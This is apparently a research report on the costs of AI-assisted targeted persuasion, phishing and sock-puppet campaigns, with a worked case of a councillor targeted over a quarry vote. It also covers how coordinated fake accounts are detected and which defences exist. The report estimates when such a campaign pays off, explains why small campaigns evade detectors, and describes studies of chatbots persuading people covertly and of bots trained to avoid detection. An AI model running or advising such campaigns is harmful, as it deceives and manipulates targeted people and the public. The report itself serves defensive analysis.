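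Fifty-four per cent of people who received a fully automated email clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For ordinary phishing emails, the share was 12 per cent. But each group had only about 25 people. The experts had also written a single email for their whole group, so the experiment didn't compare AI with a person who studies each target.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared automated and manual phishing emails in an experiment with 7,741 people at a university. Automated personalized emails cost about three cents and took 45 seconds each, and 10.0 per cent of recipients clicked. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, 24.2 per cent clicked. About 4 per cent clicked on generic emails.

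At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use, seven minutes cost $4.03. Each click then costs about $17 by hand and $0.30 with AI, so an attacker who doesn't care who clicks should use AI. An attacker with one target should compare the extra cost with the extra chance:

($4.03 − $0.03) / (0.242 − 0.100) ≈ $28

If a click from that person is worth more than $28, the handwritten email is the better choice. The threshold is approximate because only 99 handwritten emails arrived and the AI emails came from fairly small open-weight models. A better model might match the click rate of the handwritten emails.

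People with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on the automated emails. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and used fewer of the details that made an email personal. Prominent people may also be more wary of strangers. If either explanation is right, the councillor's long public record may do less to make a cheap profile effective than an operator expects.

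### Supervising the accounts

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much supervision an AI campaign needs over several weeks. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, people spent about a minute checking an email even when it needed no changes, and they edited the text of 48 per cent of the emails, mostly by a word or two. Single emails are easier to check than messages from six personas, which must be consistent with one another and with what each persona has already told the councillor.

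Half an hour of supervision a day for five weeks would total 17.5 hours. That would cost $605 at the American wage, or $96 at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use for attackers abroad. The half hour is an invented figure, but even with a much lower one, supervision would probably cost more than the accounts, text and profile combined.

### Getting a person's attention

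Chen and colleagues measured the price of attention by recruiting people to talk to a political chatbot in three ways.

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies | $2.39 | $48 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |

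In the last case, advertising cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the AI added five cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. A free AI model would therefore have made each conversation only about 1 per cent cheaper.

Even someone who talks to a chatbot every day may not give it an opening to argue for a particular view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to have at least ten conversations a week with it. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. After five weeks, only a third of these participants had encountered the subject. The researchers then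 added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent still never encountered it.

The quarry operator has an advantage because the councillor reads what residents write, and roads, jobs and school roofs are all easy to connect to the quarry. To win over other targets, an attacker has to offer something more valuable than a comment. Jia Tan got Lasse Collin's attention with months of good programming, and Jason Saayman's attackers built him a convincing company workspace. AI can probably now do some of that work, so it may reduce the effort needed to get a target's attention when the target wants something that software can produce.

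### The price of an average changed mind

The cost per changed mind in the table above comes from a simple formula:

cost per changed mind = spending per person approached ÷ (chance of exposure × added chance of change)

The advertisement offering $1 shows how it works. Chen and colleagues spent about $264 on advertising and rewards, and 8,253 people saw the advertisement, so the spending per person approached was 3.2 cents. Of those people, 102 typed at least one message to the chatbot, a chance of exposure of 1.24 per cent. The added chance of change was 5 per cent, the effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment. Then:

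$0.032 ÷ (0.0124 × 0.05) ≈ $52

Running the AI adds another dollar. The other two estimates use prices that already cover a completed conversation, so the chance of exposure is 1 and the results are $2.39 ÷ 0.05 = $48 and $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74.

Chen and colleagues compared these figures with the cost of persuading people through video advertisements on YouTube. In the survey experiment, the video had been as persuasive as the chatbot. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 views cost about $50, so if the video worked as well on YouTube as in the survey, each changed mind would cost a dollar. But people often ignore advertisements, so the researchers assumed that the video would keep only 1 per cent of its survey effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 specialists they had asked, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. That raises the video's cost to $100 per changed mind.

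The comparison depends almost entirely on that choice. The specialists' median estimate was 14 per cent. The table shows the results for the same data under several assumptions, using the cheapest conversations.

| Assumption | Video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Video keeps 1% of its survey effect, chatbot keeps 100% | $100 | $48 |
| Both keep 100% | $1 | $48 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | $341 |
| Both keep 1% | $100 | $4,780 |
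| Video keeps 1% and costs what Google quotes, chatbot keeps 100% | $5–$16 | $48 |

A conversation costs about 48 times as much as a view and had the same effect after five weeks. The chatbot is cheaper for the same effect only if it keeps at least 48 times as much of its survey effect as the video does. Even if the chatbot keeps all of its effect, the video is cheaper if it keeps more than 2.1 per cent. The last row doesn't depend on the specialists' median. Google quoted $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, and at that price the video is cheaper for the same effect even with the largest cut.

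Someone who answers a chatbot is paying attention, while someone who can't skip an advertisement may look away, so 14 per cent is probably too low for the chatbot. But 100 per cent is probably too high. Chen and colleagues noticed that the people they recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less engaged than those on Prolific, and warned that the estimate could be too favourable to the chatbot.

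The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that an AI persuades much less when it has to hide its purpose. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas one open attempt moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and open persuasion had an effect of 21 points. Part of the gap arose because some people never encountered the chatbot's hidden argument, but even among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If a persona's passing remarks also kept a fifth of the effect, the $48 cost would rise to about $250.

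The comparison isn't exact, because some participants had encountered the hidden argument weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation had only just ended. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. And because the chatbot had no invented life story or allies, the experiment provides little evidence of what six apparent neighbours could add.

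### Why $48 does not buy a chosen person

For $48, an operator can pay for about 20 conversations with volunteers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and expect one more person to agree at the end than would have agreed otherwise. The operator can't choose who that person is. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a particular councillor is unlikely to be among them.

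Spending the same money on 20 attempts to persuade the councillor would not have the same result. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

But the attempts may not be independent. Suppose the argument persuades one person in 20 on the first attempt and never persuades the others. If the operator doesn't know whether the councillor is persuadable, the chance of success is 5 per cent, however many attempts the operator makes. The same $48 could therefore buy a 64 per cent chance or a 5 per cent chance, and the average cost per changed mind can't show which is closer to the truth.

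The limited evidence favours the lower end. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. Both groups saw only a few short persuasive remarks, and six personas with different arguments could be more persuasive than one chatbot that returns to the same subject. More attempts also give the target more chances to notice. Participants who had the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

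### When a campaign is worth its cost

For an operator with one target, the useful comparison is between the cost of the whole campaign and what it can be expected to gain. A campaign is worth attempting if:

value of the action × added chance of getting it > total cost

Only the added chance counts, because an operator gains nothing from a vote that the councillor would have cast anyway.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the earlier study, applies a similar rule to phishing for money. It assumes that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one, a rate borrowed from ordinary online marketing. With a click rate of 54 per cent, an automated email earns about $1.70 on average. That easily covers a few cents of computing and a minute of work, but not half an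 hour of an American expert's time.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system took 260 hours, worth $16,120. An attacker would have to target between 2,832 and 45,860 people to recover that cost, depending on how many clicks lead to money. Today's coding tools would probably lower the build cost. The researchers make an exception for emails aimed at one valuable person, such as the one that caught John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and they leave espionage and political aims out of their model. Most campaigns of the kind this report describes would fall under those exceptions.

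Two invented examples show how much the value of the target matters. In the first, a small hotel wants a guest to delete a bad review that will cost it $200 in bookings. A few friendly fake accounts raise the chance of deletion by 5 percentage points, so the expected gain is $10. Accounts, text and a profile cost $3, and five hours of supervision at $5.47 an hour cost $27, so the hotel spends $30 and loses $20. If AI cut the supervision to one hour, the total would fall to about $8.50 and the hotel would gain $1.50. At that margin, a firm selling this service would need more than 10,000 such guests to recover a build cost of $16,120.

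In the second example, the quarry permit is worth $2 million to the company, and the councillor's vote decides the matter because the rest of the council is evenly split. If the campaign raises the chance of a yes vote by one percentage point, the expected gain is $20,000. The operator could spend $5,000 on local research and careful human supervision and still expect to net $15,000. At that price, the campaign would break even if it raised the chance by a quarter of a point, an effect far too small for any experiment described here to detect.

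The expected cost also includes the risk of being caught. If the campaign has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the company $500,000 in legal fees, fines and lost business, the expected cost rises by $50,000 and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below 3 per cent. For a local company, this risk may be a much stronger deterrent than the price of accounts or text, but an operator in a country that does not extradite suspects can almost ignore it.

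### Which costs AI has cut

The table lists the quarry campaign's direct costs, using the invented workload of 200 posts and half an hour of supervision a day. The labour cost ranges use the Russian and American wages.

| Part of the campaign | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six surviving accounts | $1–$41 | $1–$41 |
| 200 posts and replies | $88 | $25 |
| Profile and first message | $3–$20 | $0.04 |
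| Supervision | $96–$605 | Not measured |
| The councillor's attention | No known price | No known price |

AI has made writing and profiling much cheaper, but it saves less than $100 on both for one campaign. That makes no difference to someone pursuing a $2 million permit, who could always have afforded a writer. AI matters more to an operator who has many low-value targets, or who couldn't have hired someone with the necessary skill at any reasonable price, such as the recruiter in Anthropic's report who needed a Syrian dialect.

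AI has not made accounts last longer by itself, and it can't make a busy stranger read a message. Cheaper text also doesn't reduce what an operator stands to lose if someone traces the accounts. The cost of supervision could still change the most. If each campaign like this one needs half an hour of supervision a day, one full-time employee could run about 16. If the agents needed only a minute a day, the same employee could run nearly 500, and the American wage bill per campaign would fall from $605 to about $20.

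## How coordinated fake accounts are detected

Fake accounts can be detected in three ways. One is to examine a single account's profile and activity. Another is to test whether AI wrote a piece of text. The third is to compare accounts and look for groups that behave too much alike to be independent.

### A botnet that gave itself away

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe a botnet (a network of automated accounts under one operator) of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency and three dubious news sites. They found it because the operator carelessly let some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals, which included the words "as an AI language model". They searched for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts, but of 100 that they checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people sharing the chatbot's answers. Some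 of the others linked to the same three websites, and the researchers used those links to find the rest of the network.

Botometer, a popular tool that scored single accounts on more than 1,000 features, recognized almost none of the bots. A text detector from OpenAI did better when the researchers averaged its scores over each account's posts. It reached an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, with recall, the share of fakes that the detector flags:

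F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The clearest sign was that the bots followed one another heavily, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group. But the researchers looked for this pattern after they had found the network. A more careful operator would not have posted the refusals, so this botnet probably makes detection look easier than it usually is.

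### Judging one account at a time

The newest detectors of single accounts have very high reported accuracy. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile data, the order in which an account posts, replies and retweets, and scores from two AI-text detectors. It correctly classified 98.5 per cent of accounts in a dataset built from the 2023 botnet and 97.5 per cent in a dataset of simulated bots from 2024. Several older detectors did little better than guessing on the simulated bots.

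These figures come from favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the system on different accounts from the same dataset, and did not test it on a botnet absent from the training data. Profile data alone did as well as the full system on the 2023 accounts and slightly better on the simulated ones, while the posts alone gave about 80 per cent. The detector may therefore have learned differences specific to these profiles, which may not help it detect another operator's accounts. In the 2023 dataset, the human accounts' posts are years older than the bots' posts, so some of the difference between them could be due to age.

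*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 human participants and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. When detectors built for other bots were first applied to these bots, only 35 to 56 per cent of the accounts they flagged were bots. About half of the accounts in the comparison were bots, so random flagging would have done about as well.

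Retraining the detectors on some of the experiment's accounts helped a great deal. The most precise combination, which also used reports from participants, reached 87 per cent precision and caught 68 per cent of the bots. But a platform can retrain a detector this way only after somebody has identified part of the campaign.

### Judging the text

Text detectors have the same difficulty with unfamiliar AI models. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated about half a million short posts on 11 controversial topics and tested whether detectors could tell them from human posts. A detector trained on posts from OpenAI's GPT-4o was 99.9 per cent accurate on that model. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent for a version of GPT-4o adapted to ordinary social-media writing, even though the detector had trained on that version's posts.

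Detectors trained only on text from the standard models scored between 50 and 56 per cent on text from the adapted ones, where guessing would score 50. GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5 per cent on standard GPT-4o to 49.4 per cent on the adapted version. A text detector's accuracy therefore depends heavily on having examples from the model the operator uses, which a defender rarely has. The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to recognize.

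Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not identify sock puppets by itself, because a real person might use AI to translate or polish a comment, and an operator might write a fake account's comments by hand.

### Comparing accounts with one another

Coordination detectors rest on the assumption that independent people rarely do the same unusual things. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method and applied it to five cases. One concerned Twitter posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organization in Syria that was a target of disinformation. The method has five steps:

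1. List each account's traces, meaning records of what it did. Here the traces were the posts that it retweeted. The researchers left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, because they offered too little to compare.
2. Give more weight to rare traces. Two accounts that both retweet a celebrity have little in common, but two that retweet the same obscure post may be connected.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
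4. Link the most similar pairs. In this case the researchers kept the top 0.5 per cent of links.
5. Find the clusters of linked accounts and examine them by hand.

A standard formula for the weights in the second step is:

weight = times the account shared the post × ln(*N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of accounts in the sample and *n* is the number that shared the post. In a sample of 1,000 accounts, a post that 500 of them shared gets a weight of 0.69, while a post that only five shared gets 5.30. The third step uses cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the two accounts' lists of weights, then:

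similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

The similarity score is 1 for two accounts that shared the same posts equally often, and 0 for two with no posts in common. If two accounts each shared the same popular post and one rare post, their score is 1 when the rare post is also the same, but only 0.02 when the rare posts differ, because the popular post has so little weight.

In the White Helmets data, the method found one group of accounts that promoted the organization and another that attacked it. The researchers also used other traces, such as images, sequences of hashtags and the times of posts. They checked the accounts in three of the five cases with bot detectors, and in two of those cases most of the coordinated accounts looked human. Comparing accounts can therefore expose a group whose members would each seem genuine if checked alone, including accounts that people run by hand.

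However, coordination does not prove deception. The largest cluster in the hashtag study had 404 accounts that posted messages supporting gun control through the same app. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and can be hard to tell from a malicious swarm. In the quarry dispute, real opponents who copy their comments from a leaflet could look more suspicious than the operator's six accounts.

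### When the wording varies

AI-written text has less of the repeated wording and clumsy language that exposed older fake accounts. But the accounts still serve one operator's purpose, so they tend to make the same claims and take the same side.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors find coordinated AI-written channels. They placed campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels among real messages from the app Telegram, so they knew which channels were fake. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day, plus one or four that promoted an invented story. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronized timing failed once the campaign varied these features. A detector that compared the meaning of posts still found campaigns that promoted the story heavily, even when some channels wrote in English and others in Russian, but it missed campaigns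 that promoted it lightly.

The detector of shared meaning also raised false alarms more often for some political perspectives than for others, so a platform that acted on it alone could penalize one side of a dispute. In an exploratory test with simulated users, Usman and Williamson found that a measure of similar meaning failed to distinguish endorsing a claim from rebutting it. A detector with this fault could link the fake birdwatcher to a neighbour who is arguing with him.

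A method that detects one campaign well may do much worse on others. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026), methods based on shared retweets and synchronized activity both had F1 scores of 0.99 on the 2023 botnet. On 32 other influence campaigns, the retweet method averaged 0.53 and the synchronization method averaged 0.76. A new method, which measures how an account's habits change over time, averaged 0.88 on those campaigns. However, it had the advantage of learning from labelled accounts, apparently including others from the same campaign, so its score on an undiscovered campaign could be much lower.

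### Why most flagged accounts can be real

Most of these tests used datasets in which about half of the accounts were fake. Fake accounts are usually much rarer on a real platform, so a larger share of the accounts a detector flags there are real. Suppose one account in 1,000 is fake, and a detector flags 95 per cent of fake accounts and 1 per cent of real ones. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 of the 100 fake accounts and 999 of the 99,900 real ones. Only about 9 per cent of the 1,094 flagged accounts would be fake.

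In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are fake, *d* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of real accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged accounts that are fake = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows how the same detector would perform in different places.

| Share of accounts that are fake | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|
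| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Better detectors can also flag mostly real people when fake accounts are rare. Wang and colleagues' results for the 2023 botnet imply that their system caught 98.7 per cent of the bots and wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of the people. If one account in 1,000 were fake, only about 5 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

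Yang and Menczer applied their text-based method to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had just one or two very short posts, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

Combining different kinds of evidence can reduce the number of real accounts wrongly flagged. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 1,094 flagged accounts, it would still flag about 90 fakes and 10 real accounts, so 90 per cent of the remaining accounts would be fake. This works only if the detectors' errors are independent. Two text detectors might both misclassify the same short posts, so combining a text detector with evidence of coordination is probably more useful.

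### How well people recognize AI accounts

People do only slightly better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a single post. Dawkins and colleagues tested 250 participants on tweets. The participants were right 61 per cent of the time when the AI tweets came from standard GPT-4o, and 54 per cent when they came from an adapted version.

A whole account provides more clues, but people still miss many bots. In the five-day experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, participants could earn a bonus for identifying bots accurately. They reported 77 accounts, 42 of which were bots, but missed another 38 bots. Some of those 38 may have posted little or nothing, because each campaign began with most of its accounts in reserve.

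The participants also reported 35 of the 225 real people, or 16 per cent. If one account in 1,000 were fake and their error rates stayed the same, only about one in 300 reported accounts would be a bot. Ordinary users earn no bonus, so they would probably report fewer accounts, both fake and real. The control group in the study by Proma and colleagues also raised false alarms.

The participants did not become significantly more accurate over the five days, during which nobody told them whether their reports were right. Reports were more reliable when participants agreed. Bots made up 47 per cent of the accounts with one report, 63 per cent of those with two and 86 per cent of those with four. The last figure is uncertain because only seven accounts had exactly four reports.

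People and software also tended to flag different accounts, which is probably why adding human reports to the retrained detectors raised the best precision from 83 to 87 per cent.

### Why a small campaign is hard to see

Pooling reports does little to expose a campaign against one person, because hardly anyone except the target has a reason to examine the accounts. In a large campaign, thousands of people see the posts, and a few of them may report an account or alert a journalist. The quarry accounts' comments might reach a few hundred residents, most of whom would have no reason to suspect an account that poses as a retired teacher and praises the road repairs.

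A small group of fake accounts is also hard to distinguish from accounts that look similar by chance. Six accounts form 15 pairs, while a sample of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million. If one in a million pairs of independent accounts looked suspiciously similar, the sample would contain about 50 coincidental pairs, compared with at most 15 from the operator's six accounts. Six accounts that were all linked to one another would still stand out, because the coincidental pairs would mostly be scattered across the sample, but a detector needs enough data on every account to find all those links.

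A detector would often have too few posts to work with. Pacheco and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets, eight tweets or five tweets with images, depending on which behavior they were comparing in each case. If the six quarry accounts published 200 posts in five weeks, as in the cost estimate, each would average about 33, and few of those might be retweets or images. A lower minimum would include more of the quiet accounts but would also produce more coincidental matches. The smallest campaigns in the Telegram test had five channels, close to the operator's six accounts, but each channel published at least 11 posts a day, compared with about one for each quarry account.

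These tests may understate what a platform can do. Researchers usually work with public posts and profiles, but a platform can also check whether accounts share a device or an internet connection, which can link accounts that have hardly posted. AI companies found several of the networks removed in 2026 through the operators' use of their models. They don't have this evidence when an operator runs an open-weight model on private computers.

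### What the target can see

If the quarry accounts contact the councillor on several services, each company sees only some of them. One might see a comment under her post, another a message in the parents' group and a third an email. The councillor sees all of them, and knows that they began after the council scheduled the vote and that each conversation has gradually turned to the quarry.

The councillor can also use local knowledge that a detector lacks. A detector would not flag a comment about the quarry paying for the school roof, but she might remember that the council paid for it. In the experiment on the private social network, native English speakers identified bots much better than other participants, with an F1 score of 0.52 compared with 0.15. La Gatta and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the American issues the bots discussed mattered as well as language. Participants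 who liked and followed bots more often were also better at identifying them, though that might be because attentive users are more active in general.

The base rate of fake accounts is also higher among accounts that contact the target than on the platform as a whole. Suppose 40 new accounts contact the councillor in the weeks before the vote, and the operator runs six of them. About 94 per cent of the accounts that the detector from the earlier example flagged in this group would be fake, compared with 9 per cent across the platform.

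A councillor does not know in advance whether she is the target of a campaign, and most councillors will never face one. If all 40 accounts belonged to real people, the detector would still have a 33 per cent chance of flagging at least one of them. A single warning is therefore weak evidence, and acting on it could mean accusing a real resident of being a bot. The chance of three or more false alarms among 40 real people is less than 1 per cent if the errors are independent. They might not be independent if, for example, a dozen genuine supporters of the quarry copied their comments from the same leaflet.

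## What platforms, AI companies and targets can do

A campaign fails if any one of its steps fails, so a defence can work without identifying every fake account. Researchers have tested very few defences against campaigns aimed at one person. Most of the evidence comes from studies of mass manipulation or of single conversations with a chatbot.

### Removing accounts and limiting contact

Removing fake accounts disrupts the second step of a campaign, keeping believable accounts alive. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how many it misses. Each loss hurts a small campaign more than a large one, because the operator can't replace a fake retired teacher whom the councillor already knows.

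Removing a fake account doesn't undo the influence it has already had. If the teacher's account vanishes in the fourth week, the councillor may assume that the teacher lost interest and go on believing what the teacher told her. Schroeder and colleagues want rules that make companies disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a process for dealing with false positives. Notifying everyone the account had contacted would probably help a single target more than removing the account. But a mistaken notice would also do more harm than a mistaken removal, because the platform would be telling a councillor that a real constituent doesn't exist.

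Platforms can also limit contact from new accounts, for example by holding their messages in a separate folder. This makes the target less likely to see the messages, and exposure is what operators find hardest to buy. No published experiment appears to have measured how well it works against a targeted campaign. It would do little for the councillor, who reads public comments anyway, and it could hide messages she ought to see from residents who joined the platform to talk about the quarry. It should help more against harassment, which works only if the target sees the messages.

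### Phone numbers and identity documents

At the average price for X or Instagram, a phone check would add only about 60 cents to the total cost of the six quarry accounts. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) consider phone numbers and email addresses too easy to collect, and point out that virtual cards have weakened credit card checks.

Identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk, though AI can now produce convincing images of fake ones. Requiring them also burdens honest users more. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely.

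A document check can help against a local operator even if it doesn't stop the accounts, because it leaves a record that could lead investigators to the quarry company. In the earlier cost example, the risk of exposure was enough to make the campaign unprofitable.

### Location labels

In November 2025, X began showing on each profile the country or region from which the account appears to operate. This makes a fake persona harder to believe when the locations don't match, as when an account supposedly run by a retired teacher in a small town appears to operate from another continent.

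Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. For half of them, X's label contradicted the claim. The researchers followed all the accounts for seven weeks before the labels appeared and 14 weeks afterwards, and compared the two halves:

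effect of the labels = change in posting by mismatched accounts − change in posting by matched accounts

The mismatched accounts posted 13.1 per cent less than they would have if they had followed the other accounts' trend. The fall was 29.2 per cent for accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4 per cent for those in Asia, with no clear change for those in Europe. Replies to Americans fell by 10.3 per cent, while replies to people elsewhere did not change significantly. This suggests that some operators stopped posing as Americans once anybody could check an account's location.

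Readers reacted much less to the labels. The average number of reposts and replies per post stayed about the same, with a margin of error from a 6.7 per cent fall to a 4.6 per cent rise. Many readers may never have seen the labels, which X displays on the profile page rather than beside each post. The labels might help a wary councillor more than the average reader, because she could open the profile of everyone who writes to her about the quarry, but Chuai and colleagues did not test that.

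A mismatch is also weak evidence of deception. People move abroad without updating their profiles, and the mismatched accounts were more likely to post about scams and cryptocurrency but no more likely to lean left or right. Axios (2025) reported that X stopped showing the country where an account was created soon after the feature launched, and admitted that this data was unreliable for old accounts. By then, false claims that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel had already spread. Researchers quoted by Michigan Public (2025) cautioned against treating location as the only reason to doubt an account. If the quarry operator works from the same country as the councillor, the labels will make the six accounts look more genuine.

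Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) argues that the labels endanger journalists and activists who have fled their countries. X lets users show a region instead of a country, and presents this option as protection for people in places where speech carries penalties. Human Rights Watch says users still appear unable to hide their location entirely, and wants X either to let them opt out or to turn the feature off. Exiled dissidents are among the main targets of harassment by fake accounts, so the labels could expose some of the people who most need protection from sock puppets.

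### Proof that each account is a different person

The most ambitious proposal is the personhood credential, a digital certificate that shows its holder is human and discloses nothing else about them. An issuer, such as a government, gives one to each eligible person after a check that includes an offline part, such as a visit or a physical document. The holder shows it to websites through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. In their 2024 design, Adler and colleagues assumed that AI could neither pass as a person offline nor break the best cryptography.

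The design requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential and that the holder appear under a different pseudonym on every website. Neither the websites nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms, even if they work together. A website can therefore limit how many accounts a person opens, and keep out someone it has banned, without learning who that person is.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls access, and they accept that a website might allow a person more than one account. Both choices weaken the limit:

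people an operator needs = accounts wanted ÷ (issuers the site accepts × accounts allowed per credential)

Personhood credentials are a much stronger defence against mass campaigns than against a campaign of six accounts like the quarry operator's. If a site accepts two issuers and allows three accounts per credential, running the botnet of 1,140 accounts that Yang and Menczer found would require the credentials of 190 people, while the quarry operator would need only one person's. If the site allowed one account per credential, the quarry operator would need the credentials of three people.

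The privacy protection also lets an operator pose as a retired teacher on one service and a young father on another, with no way for anyone to connect the two. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also hand a verified account to an AI to run a romance scam. They answer that a scammer with one profile will have less success than one with many. That is true of the scammer's total income, but it does little to protect a victim who meets only one persona and may trust it more because it has a badge.

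The other objections concern honest users:

- **Exclusion.** People without documents, refugees and older people who struggle with technology could lose access to services. Adler and colleagues reply that websites should require credentials only for extra features, and that credentials could open some services to people who now lack any digital identity.
- **Anonymity.** People may speak less freely if they fear that someone can trace the credential, even if nobody can. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents, whose unverified posts would then be easier to dismiss as fake. Having several issuers would help only if dissidents could reach one outside the government's control.
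- **Power.** Issuers and large websites would decide who counts as verified. The proposed remedies are audits, public source code, minimal data storage and democratic oversight, all of which depend on somebody enforcing them.
- **Theft and sale.** People can steal, lend or sell credentials. Schroeder and colleagues suggest periodic re-verification, which would reduce the problem but add to the burden on everyone else.

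By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of this idea. In March, Reddit announced that accounts showing signs of automation would have to prove that a human was present. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first methods were passkeys (sign-in keys stored on a device) and Apple's Face ID. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that no system Reddit used would show it a user's real identity or show a third party the user's Reddit name.

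These checks show that a person is present, but one person can pass them for six accounts. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* reports that the checks apply only to accounts that look suspicious, for example because they write unusually fast, and that Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI. An account that posts one comment a day might never be checked.

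World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, comes closer to checking that each person is unique. Its device, the Orb, scans the iris. Nusca (2026) writes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that the company encrypts the result so that it can't read users' identities, and keeps no central database of individuals. In October 2026 World announced that the video-meeting service Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, were adopting its badges. The same month it opened its app to people in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb. Adler and colleagues mention that some governments had restricted World's data collection and some had later lifted the restrictions.

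Badges in video meetings address the method that attackers used against Jason Saayman, who met a group of supposed colleagues online. He needed proof that they worked for the company they named. Proof that they were human would not have been enough, because they may well have been. Nusca reports that Zoom's badge also signals that people are who they claim to be. That would be more useful in such a case, provided that the target expects badges and worries when they are missing.

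### Refusals, bans and tests

AI companies can interfere with profiling, keeping personas consistent and arguing, the steps that need text. A refusal does little to hinder an operator if another tool is available. After ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, related efforts continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. Refusals also affect honest users, such as novelists who need invented characters or residents who want help with a letter to the council.

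Bans have the same weakness. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned a new set of accounts linked to the operation, and that their operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes dividing work among several models in this way as a growing pattern. Each company then sees only part of the campaign, much as each platform sees only some of the six quarry accounts.

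The larger benefit of monitoring may be the evidence it produces, which many of the takedown reports are based on. A company that finds a target's name in an operator's plans could warn that person while the campaign is still running. But monitoring requires the company to examine its users' conversations, including those of people with good reasons to keep them private.

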